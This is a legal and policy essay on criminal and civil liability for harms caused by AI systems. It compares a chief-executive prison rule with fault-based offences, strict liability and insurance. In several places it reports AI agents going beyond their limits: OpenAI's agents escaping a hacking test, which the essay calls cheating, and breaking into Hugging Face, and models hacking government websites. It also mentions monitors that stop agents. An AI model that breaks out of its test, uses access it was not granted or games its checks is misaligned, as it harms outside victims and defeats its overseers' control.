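The two comparisons that include the threat of prison both found more caution, but they measure the effect of the whole Sarbanes–Oxley Act, not of that threat alone. *How did the Sarbanes–Oxley Act affect managerial incentives?* (Hillier and colleagues, 2021) examined company takeovers and concluded that executives had begun to respond differently to incentives to take risks, and that changes in their pay could not fully explain the new caution. This is consistent with fear of personal liability, although the study did not isolate its effect.

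Even if the Act made companies more cautious, some of that caution may have been useful. Litvak's term "defensive management" covers the wasteful kind, such as redundant meetings, needless outside opinions and keeping an inefficient method because a new one would need new controls. But a chief executive who cancels a venture because she doesn't understand it and is afraid to sign for it may save her shareholders from a large loss. Both kinds of caution can lower the investment figures.

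### Two cases against security chiefs

In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign confidentiality agreements, and he kept the theft from the commission. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025). An appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (Judge McKeown, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026). Prosecutors never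 charged the man who was Uber's chief executive at the time of the theft.

The other case followed the discovery in 2020 that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. The suit was civil, so Brown did not face prison. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024 but let a narrow fraud claim proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC dropped the remaining claim in November 2025. It said in its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

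Sullivan concealed a crime, and the surviving claim against Brown concerned what the company had told the public, so neither case punished a man simply because hackers had got in. Even so, in Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), 78% of 650 security chiefs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) dates the survey to July and August 2025, when the SEC's case was much weakened but still pending. Splunk has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software, and people can worry about a risk without acting on it.

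There is little sign that the worry drove people out of the job. IANS (2025), a research firm, found that 15% of security chiefs in the United States and Canada had changed employers in the past year, up from 11%. But the survey covered only people still working as security chiefs, so it missed anyone who had left the role. In a survey reported by Security Magazine, only 15% of respondents thought the prospect of prosecution would deter people from seeking the role, while 49% thought it would make security staff more accountable.

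If candidates had become scarce, companies would probably have had to raise pay a lot, since people usually want extra pay for bearing risk. IANS found that average pay rose by 6.7% in 2025, continuing a trend of smaller annual increases. Pay did not jump suddenly, though a weak job market could have hidden some of the effect.

Insurance changed more clearly. In 2023, 38% of security chiefs had no cover under their companies' directors and officers insurance, and another 18% didn't know whether they had any, according to Dark Reading's *New Regulations Make D&O Insurance a Must for CISOs*. By 2025 more than half were covered, up from 40% the year before, according to IANS. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISOs Turn to Indemnity Insurance as Breach Pressure Mounts* reports that 72% of 400 security leaders were taking out personal insurance, though the survey came from Panaseer, a security firm. Such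 policies can pay for lawyers and some settlements, but they would offer much less protection against prison.

Employers took some precautions that might also improve security. Holland & Knight's *Companies Are Adjusting Their Policies in Response to CISO Liability Jitters* (2025) describes a survey of 1,800 technology leaders in which 41% said security chiefs were taking a larger part in board decisions, 38% reported more legal support for security staff, and 38% said they were checking security disclosures more closely. In the survey that Security Magazine covered, 41% said personal liability had made boards take security more seriously, but only 10% said the board's support had produced a larger budget.

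The evidence on record-keeping is mostly about what people feared. The SEC had quoted SolarWinds employees' internal warnings about weak security. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders thought this would discourage security chiefs from writing down the flaws they found. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* reports that personal liability was influencing how security leaders documented risks. This could mean they wrote less, or that they kept careful notes to show they had warned the board. No one appears to have counted such records before and after the two cases.

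An earlier Splunk survey found that 21% of security chiefs had been pressured to keep quiet about a compliance problem, while 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their employer ignored the rules. The survey doesn't show whether the cases changed anyone's behaviour. But Sullivan's crime was hiding the theft, so the cases at least gave security chiefs a reason to speak up, whereas the chief-executive rule would give an executive a reason to stay silent about her AI system's crimes.

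### What AI companies might give up

In most American states, a person who diagnosed strangers' illnesses all day without a licence would be committing a crime. Unless the law made an exception, a chief executive whose chatbot did the same could therefore be guilty even when its advice was good. She could remove most of that risk by having the chatbot refuse medical questions and tell people to see a doctor. This would cost the company little if it made most of its money elsewhere, but people who could not see a doctor would lose a source of help.

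Emotional support presents a similar problem. Many people find it comforting to talk to a chatbot, but a few have killed themselves after long conversations with one, and encouraging a suicide is a crime in many states. A company could train the chatbot to recognise danger and respond well, which would take time and sometimes fail. Ending any conversation that mentioned despair would be cheaper and protect the chief executive better, but people with nobody else to talk to would lose that support.

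In March 2018 Congress passed a law under which people who run a website with the intent to promote prostitution face up to ten years in prison. Within days Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, closed its entire American personal advertisements section, including advertisements that had nothing to do with prostitution. It said that keeping the section would put its other services at risk. The chief-executive rule would not require intent, so this is reasonably good evidence that some AI companies would abandon the riskiest uses of their products, though it does not show how many would.

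The rule could also discourage safety tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour, if it counts them as deployment. Outside testers might stop first. The head of a small non-profit that runs a developer's model to look for dangers would have good reason to leave the work to someone else, because the non-profit earns little from it. Neither Sarbanes–Oxley nor the security cases provide evidence on whether testing would decline, so this is conjecture, though the incentive to stop is clear.

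Small deployers might also withdraw. The furniture retailer can sell sofas without a chatbot, and its chief executive is unlikely to risk prison to sell a few more warranties. Albuquerque and Zhu expected Section 404 to hurt small companies most, because much of the compliance cost is the same for companies of any size, but they found no fall in investment. Those companies, however, could not escape the law by dropping one product, and Section 404 mainly required paperwork. If small firms gave up AI while large ones hired lawyers and kept using it, the rule would also reduce competition.

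### Ways round the rule

Companies that kept their AI systems running could look for someone else to take the blame. Shipowners often put each vessel in a separate company, so that a claim over one ship cannot easily reach the rest of the fleet. An AI developer could likewise set up a shell subsidiary to run its agents. This would protect the developer from paying damages, but under the chief-executive rule the subsidiary would need to find a chief executive willing to risk prison.

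The chief executive could be a figurehead, well paid to hold the title while somebody else made the decisions. This is conjecture, because none of the surveys of security chiefs covers sham appointments, but South Korean companies hoped for similar protection from their safety chiefs. Drafters could respond by defining the chief executive as whoever actually runs the business. British company law already does something like this with "shadow directors", people whose instructions a company's directors usually follow. The definition would probably cover a founder who kept control, but it would bring back arguments about who had decided what, which the chief-executive rule was supposed to avoid.

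There is some evidence that companies move abroad. An early version of the study by Bargeron and colleagues found that new share listings had become more likely in Britain than in the United States after Sarbanes–Oxley, according to Treasury & Risk's *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007). But a company can list its shares in London without moving its engineers or giving up its American customers. To escape the chief-executive rule, only the chief executive would have to move. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, and few would treat running a company whose AI system had done wrong as a crime. When prosecutors in Paris summoned Elon Musk, he simply stayed away. Still, few American founders would want to live abroad permanently, so a threat to leave is more believable from companies that have not yet chosen where to be based.

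If only deployers were liable, a developer's chief executive could also avoid liability by publishing the model's weights and leaving others to run it. Several companies already release weights for commercial reasons, but this does not show that liability would lead more of them to do so. Companies that make their money by selling access to a model would be giving away their main product. If they published anyway, the public could be worse off, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A legislature could treat publication as deployment, but the developer's chief executive would then risk prison for crimes committed by any copy, anywhere. Those terms would deter almost everyone from publishing a model, including researchers with no wish to avoid responsibility.

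### The argument about China

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, several Republicans warned against letting AI regulation slow American companies down. Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country must keep innovating and not "fall behind China." They were discussing AI policy in general, and they would presumably find imprisoning chief executives without proof of fault more alarming than the bills before them.

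Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, disagreed with his colleagues. He said that if a company recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. This partly answers the competition argument, because somebody bears the cost of the harm even if the law doesn't make the company pay. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines. Making victims pay for such damage amounts to subsidising AI developers, which a government could do openly with tax money if it wanted to. But Hawley was talking about recklessness, so he gave no support to punishing careful executives.

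Supporters can also reply that the rule is meant to make developers somewhat more cautious. A developer that takes an extra month to seal off its tests loses time in a race with China, but the delay may also prevent the next break-in. By then, AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other businesses. Such accidents seem unlikely to strengthen a country against a rival.

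The competition argument against this rule is stronger than these replies make it seem. An American court would rarely be able to imprison the head of a Chinese company, so if American and Chinese companies' AI agents committed the same crimes against American victims, probably only the American chief executive would go to prison. Talented people might then avoid running American AI companies, or insist on slow approvals for everything.

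Nobody has a good estimate of how much this would matter. Businesses made similar predictions about Sarbanes–Oxley, and Litvak notes that a committee formed by the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, argued that the Act was hurting American companies and stock markets. The United States still has the world's largest stock market, but it might have grown faster without the Act. The effects of an AI law would be just as uncertain unless somebody planned how to measure them before the law took effect.

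### Telling useful caution from loss

Suppose that after the rule takes effect, a chatbot refuses 100,000 more medical questions a month. That figure alone doesn't show whether the refusals helped or harmed people. Researchers would have to obtain the answers the chatbot would have given, perhaps by running the old version on a sample of the questions, and ask doctors to judge them. If 50 of the answers would have caused serious harm and 1,000 would have led someone to get to hospital in time, the refusals did more harm than good. Researchers would also need to know what people did next, since someone who then called a doctor lost much less than someone who gave up or asked a worse chatbot.

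They would also need a comparison group. A legislature could apply the rule first to companies above a certain size, as the SEC did with Section 404 and South Korea did with its workplace law. To avoid the confusion over Sarbanes–Oxley, it would have to give every company the same duties to test and keep records, and vary only the threat of prison. Comparing companies just above and just below the cutoff could then show what the threat added. This would work better for the furniture retailer and its competitors than for the largest developers, which are too few to divide into groups.

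The losses would probably become visible before the benefits. A large company refuses enough conversations to measure changes from week to week, but serious crimes by AI systems may be too rare to measure changes even over several years. Researchers could partly correct for this by counting near misses, such as when a monitor stops an agent that is trying to enter an outside server. They could also count the dangerous tests each developer ran before a release and the problems those tests found. Fewer tests would be a bad sign, but fewer problems could mean either that the models were safer or that people had stopped looking for them.

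All these figures would come from companies whose chief executives might go to prison because of them. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA. The aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to penalise them. But the protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and under the chief-executive rule the most informative AI incidents would be crimes.

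## Alternatives that require fault or only payment

A legislature worried about losing useful services and honest reports could choose something milder than the chief-executive rule. It could punish only companies or people who were at fault, or make companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause without punishing anyone. Lawmakers and scholars in the United States and Britain have worked out versions of both. These versions differ in who is liable, what a prosecutor or victim has to prove, what defence is available and what the penalty is.

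### The Hawley–Murphy bill

In early October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover break-ins by AI agents.

Published accounts of the bill differ on how much fault it requires. According to Roll Call, it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Yeh An-ting (2026), in *US Senators Push AI Agent Liability Bill*, a report for a Taiwanese news service, describes a lower standard of fault for developers: a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer that never thought about the danger could be guilty.

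The knowledge requirement would make little difference to the leading developers. OpenAI's models got out while it was measuring how well they could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. Its case would depend on whether it was reasonable to run the tests without the monitors it already had. The requirement would matter more to a small company that had adapted somebody else's model for bookkeeping and had no reason to expect it to break into a server.

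Yeh reports another test, under which an operator (a person or company that uses an agent) would be liable if it knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. If the bill uses this wording, a court might have to decide whether an AI system was reckless, which would revive the dispute over machine intent. Roll Call's version avoids this because it applies the recklessness standard to the user.

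Murphy presented the bill as a threat to individuals. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time", and Yeh reports that he included senior executives in that threat. Neither account explains what would make an executive guilty. If "developer" means the company, a conviction would lead to a fine. To imprison the chief executive, a prosecutor would presumably have to show that she was personally at fault, whereas under the chief-executive rule holding the job would be enough.

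State attorneys general could bring cases alongside the Justice Department. An AI company would again have to worry about politically motivated prosecutors in 50 states, but each prosecutor would have to prove fault. A company with good safeguards could defend itself in court instead of depending on the prosecutor's goodwill.

The bill is not law. Graham reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse described it as a plan in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. They would also have to overcome the preference for voluntary measures at the White House, where AI executives signed safety commitments on September 29 that President Trump called "morally binding".

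Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents the next day. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm saw a place for criminal law but warned that some offences require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. By LaCasse's account, his proposal was fairly narrow. Developers and deployers would be strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries connected with an AI cyber incident. For other losses, he suggested letting victims sue them under the hacking law.

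Victims can already sue a hacker under that law, but they have to show that somebody broke it, so a civil claim fails, as a prosecution would, if no human had a guilty mind. Ohm's change would help a company like Hugging Face, whose losses were not physical. He also thought that state negligence law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could support some civil cases without a new statute.

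Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos, described a case with a human culprit. An AI model guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks using login credentials. Present law covers the attacker, and the bill could also make the developer a defendant if it had done too little to stop its model from helping the attacker.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

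Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and now a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, proposed a different offence in Tech Policy Press. He modelled it on a 2023 British fraud law. Under that law, if an employee or agent of a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. It has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. For example, if a salesman at a large British furniture chain lied to customers to sell warranties, the chain would have to show a court how it trained and checked its staff.

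Slabe's offence would replace the employee with an AI system and the fraud with harm. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed the system, and that the system's conduct had caused harm above a statutory threshold. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover OpenAI's tests. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The furniture retailer that rented its chatbot would not be liable, because it did not develop the system.

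Under this offence, nobody would have to decide what an AI agent intended. But harm is not always wrongful. Suppose an AI trading agent identifies a company's shares as overpriced before anyone else does and sells them. The investors who bought them lose $50 million, but nobody has committed a crime. Slabe sees an advantage in not having to match an AI system's conduct to the elements of an existing crime, but without that requirement the legislature would need to list the kinds of harm that count, such as physical injury or damage from entering a computer without permission.

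Slabe considered leaving out the defence but rejected the idea. He accepts strict liability for damages and for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. But he argues that a criminal conviction condemns, and that the condemnation loses force if a court convicts a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right. Strict criminal liability could also discourage valuable work. Slabe contrasts AI with the transport of nuclear waste, which has one narrow purpose, so society loses little if the law deters some of it. The example is weaker than he suggests, because nuclear power stations need somebody to move their waste. But he is right that a rule covering AI in general would put a much wider range of useful work at risk. His argument is about convicting companies, and it is even stronger against convicting a person, who could go to prison.

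He also thinks a responsible laboratory would have "little to worry about". That is optimistic while experts disagree about which precautions are reasonable for an AI agent. The British government published guidance on preventing fraud about ten months before its offence took effect in September 2025, and AI developers would need similar guidance.

The older British offence of failing to prevent bribery gives some idea of how a small company might fare. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, discovered that one of its managers had paid bribes to win contracts worth £6 million, and reported this to the police. At its trial in 2018, it argued that a firm of its size needed only simple controls. The jury disagreed and convicted it. By then the firm had stopped trading and had no money, so the judge imposed no penalty. The jury did judge the company's precautions, which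 is what Slabe wants. But the case might discourage a small AI developer from reporting crimes it discovers, and a developer with no money left would have little to fear from a conviction.

The defence gives a company more reason to keep records. To prove its care, a company needs test results, monitoring logs and minutes showing what it did after each warning. Under the chief-executive rule, the same records could help a prosecutor show what the AI system did, but they could not help the executive avoid conviction, because proof of care would not be a defence. Records of ignored warnings would still hurt a company under Slabe's offence, so some managers would be tempted to delete them, but gaps in the records would make the defence harder to prove.

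Putting the burden of proof on the company would also raise a constitutional question in the United States, where prosecutors must prove every element of a crime. The Supreme Court has let legislatures require defendants to prove some defences, including in murder cases, so Slabe's version would have a fair chance of being upheld. It would be expensive, because experts would have to explain to a jury both what the AI system did and what a careful developer would have done. The chief-executive rule would require them to explain only what the system did.

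Slabe expects few convictions. He says that offences of this kind rarely produce them and that the aim is to change what companies do. But companies will take a threat less seriously if prosecutors almost never carry it out, so authorities would need to investigate regularly, even if few investigations ended in a guilty verdict.

### Counting the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would revise the existing doctrine of corporate guilt instead of creating a new offence. As Slabe describes his proposal, an AI system's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controlled the system and benefited from what it did. This is close to the LessWrong post's proposal, except that a court would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct and would not need to read a model's reasoning.

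If the furniture retailer's chatbot misdescribes the warranty once, a court can infer little about the company. If the chatbot tells 500 customers the same falsehood while complaints arrive every week, and the retailer keeps running it and keeps the money, a court could reasonably conclude that the company was willing to deceive people. The method suits small, frequent harms but works badly for an agent that shuts down a hospital on its first day, because there is no pattern yet.

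Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove, and cites METR on how complex and expensive such an investigation would be. He also objects that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt, since the law would treat whatever the AI did as the company's act. Diamantis's proposal shares this feature with the chief-executive rule, though here the company is convicted and nobody goes to prison. Prosecutors might spare a careful company, as they often do now when a junior employee breaks the law, but the company would have no right to this leniency.

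On the other hand, the proposal keeps the link to existing crimes, which Slabe drops, so the owners of the clever trading agent would not be liable. It also might not cover the July break-in, since cheating on OpenAI's own test hardly benefited the company.

### Punishing executives for what they do themselves

In 2014 two artists gave a computer program a weekly budget to buy random goods from an online black market, and it bought ecstasy pills. Swiss police seized the computer and the drugs, but prosecutors charged nobody. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch have asked whether the law should convict AI systems themselves when no person is clearly guilty. They think there is a coherent argument for it, since the law already convicts companies and sometimes punishes people without proof of intent. But they reject the idea because it would require radical legal changes and might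 have other drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

The artists' program shows why that is often enough. Anyone who tells a program to shop at random in a market full of illegal drugs can expect it to buy some. If present law doesn't cover them, a legislature could make it a crime to run an AI system recklessly. Abbott and Sarch also discuss naming a responsible person for an AI system in advance. As under the chief-executive rule, everyone would know who had to supervise the system, but that person could be punished for failing to supervise it properly instead of for everything it did.

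Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the machine's conduct from the manager's more sharply. If an approved self-driving car runs a red light while driving itself, neither the person in the driver's seat nor the chief executive of the company behind the car is guilty of a driving offence. The authorities can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the car's approval. The Act reserves prison for people who mislead the authorities about safety.

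A company commits an offence under the Act if it gives false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it has a duty to provide. It has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A senior manager who agreed to the deception or knowingly let it happen can also be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to 14 years in some cases where somebody dies or is seriously injured. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so there cannot yet be evidence of whether the Act deters offences.

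In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then part of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise's report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, but prosecutors do not appear to have charged any of its executives. The British approach is aimed at this kind of conduct, and under it prosecutors would have looked for a senior manager who knew what the report omitted.

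An executive can always obey a law like this by telling the truth. It gives her a strong reason to report what went wrong, without pushing her to withdraw a useful product or cancel a test, so it burdens society much less than the chief-executive rule. But the law can punish silence only if somebody had a duty to speak, and lawmakers would have to create that duty first. Slabe cites an analysis in the online journal Lawfare which concluded that the new state AI laws had arguably not required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

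A truthful executive could also release a dangerous system openly. The British law deals with this through its approval process, under which a company that reports a serious fault can lose permission to put the car on the road. Without a regulator that can refuse approval, punishing lies would do little to restrain an executive who openly took large risks.

A legislature could go further and punish an executive's own carelessness when it leads to grave harm. Before moving to AI policy, Slabe led work on Australian offences of this sort, under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a workplace death. An offence that requires proof of fault can therefore still carry a long sentence. In an AI version, a jury could consider whether the chief executive had ignored warnings or refused to pay for monitors, and would acquit her if she had acted reasonably.

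### Making developers pay

Someone who keeps a tiger usually has to pay for any injury it causes, however strong the cage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would put developing the most advanced AI in the same class of dangerous activities. A victim would have to prove that the AI caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. As Slabe points out, the developers in each of the summer's incidents would have been liable for any damage under this rule.

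The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* turns a similar idea into a bill that any state could adopt. The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July 2026. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines in four ways:

| Kind of harm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 or more |
| Substantial injury or illness | 500 or more people |
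| Critical infrastructure | Significant disruption |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion within 12 months |

The thresholds for deaths and injuries can apply to one event or to everything a single developer's models do in 12 months. A chatbot with a billion users could therefore reach 100 deaths through separate conversations that each led to one death. The families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused those deaths, which would be much harder than proving who caused an explosion.

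The bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, a figure it leaves in brackets so that states can change it. It exempts independent businesses that use, resell or build on the model, along with cloud providers, ordinary users and universities, so the furniture retailer would owe nothing. A developer that publishes its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if a stranger was running the copy. This would prevent developers from avoiding liability by giving a model away, but it would also discourage some from publishing at all.

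The bill might apply to chief executives personally. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls the company "through day-to-day managerial authority" over building, testing or releasing models. Passive investors and board members without that authority are exempt, but a founder who decides when models go on sale would seem to qualify. If the company could not pay for the harm from a disaster, victims could then try to take her personal fortune without proving fault. She would not go to prison or have a criminal record, but a billionaire could still lose a large amount of money.

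A state attorney general could also seek a court order or civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, though that cap would not apply when the harm is to critical infrastructure. Existing law would still cover smaller harms. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

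### What damages and insurance can do

Damages go to the people who were hurt, which a prison sentence does not do, and they can rise with the harm. If a careful company does not pay for an accident that neither it nor the victim could have prevented, the victim bears the loss, though the company may still think it unfair to pay.

Compulsory insurance could extend this to companies without much money. In the invented release decision, a company with only $20 million had no reason to spend $3 million a year on a safeguard that would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 4%. Suppose the law required it to buy $100 million of cover. If the insurer charged exactly the expected cost, the premium would be $10 million a year without the safeguard and $4 million with it. The company would install the safeguard, because spending $3 million on it would save $6 million in premiums. If the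 agent earned too little to cover both the safeguard and the premium, the company would not release it.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there and how much it helps. American steam-boiler insurers did this in the nineteenth century by sending inspectors. An AI insurer would need access to a developer's tests and logs, and people who could understand them. It could also face thousands of claims at once, because a flaw in one popular model could affect every business that uses it. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some of their policies, so a developer might be unable to buy the cover that a new law required.

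The model bill could accidentally make this worse. To stop developers from shifting their liability to customers, it cancels any contract that requires someone other than a developer to indemnify a developer, or cover its liability. The provision is presumably meant for terms imposed on business customers, since those are criticized in the bill's opening findings, but an insurance policy is also a contract of this kind. A state that adopted the wording unchanged might therefore prevent developers from insuring against the claims the bill created.

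Some disasters would do more damage than any company's assets or insurance policy could cover. Weil would have developers pay more for the smaller accidents that come before them. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that does $2 million of damage, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion. A developer worth $10 billion could pay at most that much for the catastrophe, leaving $90 billion unpaid. At odds of one in 100,000, the unpaid part amounts to $900,000 a year of expected harm that the developer can ignore. To charge the developer for that harm, a court would divide $900,000 by the 1% chance of a small break-in and add the result, $90 million, to the $2 million award for each one.

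The extra sum is a form of punitive damages, although Weil would allow it without proof of malice or recklessness. It gives a developer a reason to care about a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, and it is due while the company can still pay. The weak point is that no court could tell how large the sum should be. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the right addition is $9 million instead of $90 million. American judges might also reject the extra sum. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will seldom satisfy the constitution, and in this example they are 45 times the compensation.

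Civil liability also depends on a victim who knows about the harm and wants to sue. Hugging Face knew, but it formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that relies on good relations with the rest of the industry. He allows that it may have recovered its losses privately, in which case OpenAI still paid. But a victim that needs an AI company's business may accept much less than it lost. The furniture customer may also decide that $400 is not worth a lawsuit. Class actions can combine small claims, and an attorney general can sue when victims will not, which partly solves these problems. If nobody notices an intrusion, neither the victim nor a prosecutor can bring a case, whichever law applies.

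### The July break-in under each design

The Hugging Face break-in would have had very different consequences under these laws. The likely results below assume that each law was already in force in July 2026.

| Design | Who answers | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief-executive rule | OpenAI's chief executive | Whether an internal test counts as deployment | Guilty if it does, with prison possible |
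| Hawley–Murphy bill | OpenAI | Whether it was reckless, or lacked reasonable safeguards | Strong case on safeguards, weaker on recklessness |
| Slabe's offence | OpenAI | Size of the harm and quality of the precautions | Probably guilty if the harm reached the threshold |
| Diamantis's proposal | OpenAI | Whether it benefited, and whether there was a pattern | Doubtful |
| Offence modelled on the Automated Vehicles Act | OpenAI and any manager involved | Whether anyone misled a regulator | No offence on the known facts |
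| Weil's proposal | OpenAI | Whether its agents caused the losses | Pays, if Hugging Face claims |
| Model bill | OpenAI | Whether the harm was catastrophic | Apparently nothing to pay |

OpenAI's own findings about the monitors it had left switched off would be the main evidence on safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the version of the monitors it had in July might have missed the agents, and that nobody had seen an attack like this. Prosecutors would point to the warnings in May and on July 4. The jury and all other developers could learn from that argument whether OpenAI had been careless. Under the chief-executive rule, the trial would hardly address that question.

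The model bill is strict and might reach executives personally, yet it would do nothing about the event that led many people to demand new laws. Its supporters can reply that a state should reserve its harshest civil liability for disasters. But small break-ins are the best warning of larger ones, and a developer that pays nothing for them may not change its methods in time.

### What a conviction adds

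Slabe considers it essential that a court publicly judge the conduct unacceptable. A conviction does this, but in his view damages only transfer money from one side to the other, so a legislature that chose strict civil liability would give up that judgment. After a conviction, a court can also order the company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and make it build a supervised compliance programme. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty over its failure to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and Slabe treats that case as a precedent for punishing poor precautions as such.

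Supporters of the chief-executive rule can further argue that any rule that ends in a payment lets the people at the top of the richest companies escape punishment by paying. A company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, insure against them and pass the premium on to its customers, so the chief executive may never feel the loss. She would have to serve a prison sentence herself, and a founder with billions of dollars might fear a year in prison more than a judgment for a hundred million.

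Lawmakers can make a penalty personal and uninsurable without making it criminal. California does not allow insurance to cover punitive damages. A statute could forbid a company from reimbursing its chief executive for a penalty, or make her repay bonuses earned from a system that later did harm. In civil proceedings, British courts can ban an unfit director from running companies for up to 15 years. None of these is as frightening as prison, but a rich executive would lose money or power that she could not recover from her employer.

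Civil courts can restrain companies too. Florida used a civil suit to request an order halting the development of OpenAI's models, and the institute's model bill would give state attorneys general a similar power. Criminal supervision does not always reform a company. PG&E, the power company from the California wildfire case, spent five years on federal probation after a jury convicted it over a gas explosion. When the probation ended in 2022, the judge who had supervised the company wrote that it remained "a continuing menace to California".

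Public condemnation is harder to replace. Many people would feel that compensation was not enough if a company had carelessly let its agents attack a hospital. But that is a reason to convict careless people, which the Hawley–Murphy bill, Slabe's offence and a personal negligence offence would all do. If a court convicted a chief executive of fraud because a well-tested chatbot had made false statements, the public would learn nothing from the verdict about how she had behaved. After a few such cases, people might stop assuming that a convicted chief executive had done anything shameful, and convicting a reckless one would then bring less public condemnation.

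The chief-executive rule would still cover one case that these alternatives handle badly. A rich founder might take every precaution known to experts, tell the regulator the truth, and still release a system with a small chance of killing thousands of people. The harm would exceed everything he and his company own. Only the threat of prison would give him a further reason to hesitate, though it may not deter someone who has already accepted the risk of losing his whole fortune. A court could treat the release as reckless if the danger was large enough, but only after the deaths. A regulator with the power to refuse permission could stop the release beforehand, provided it understood the system about as well as the founder's own engineers.
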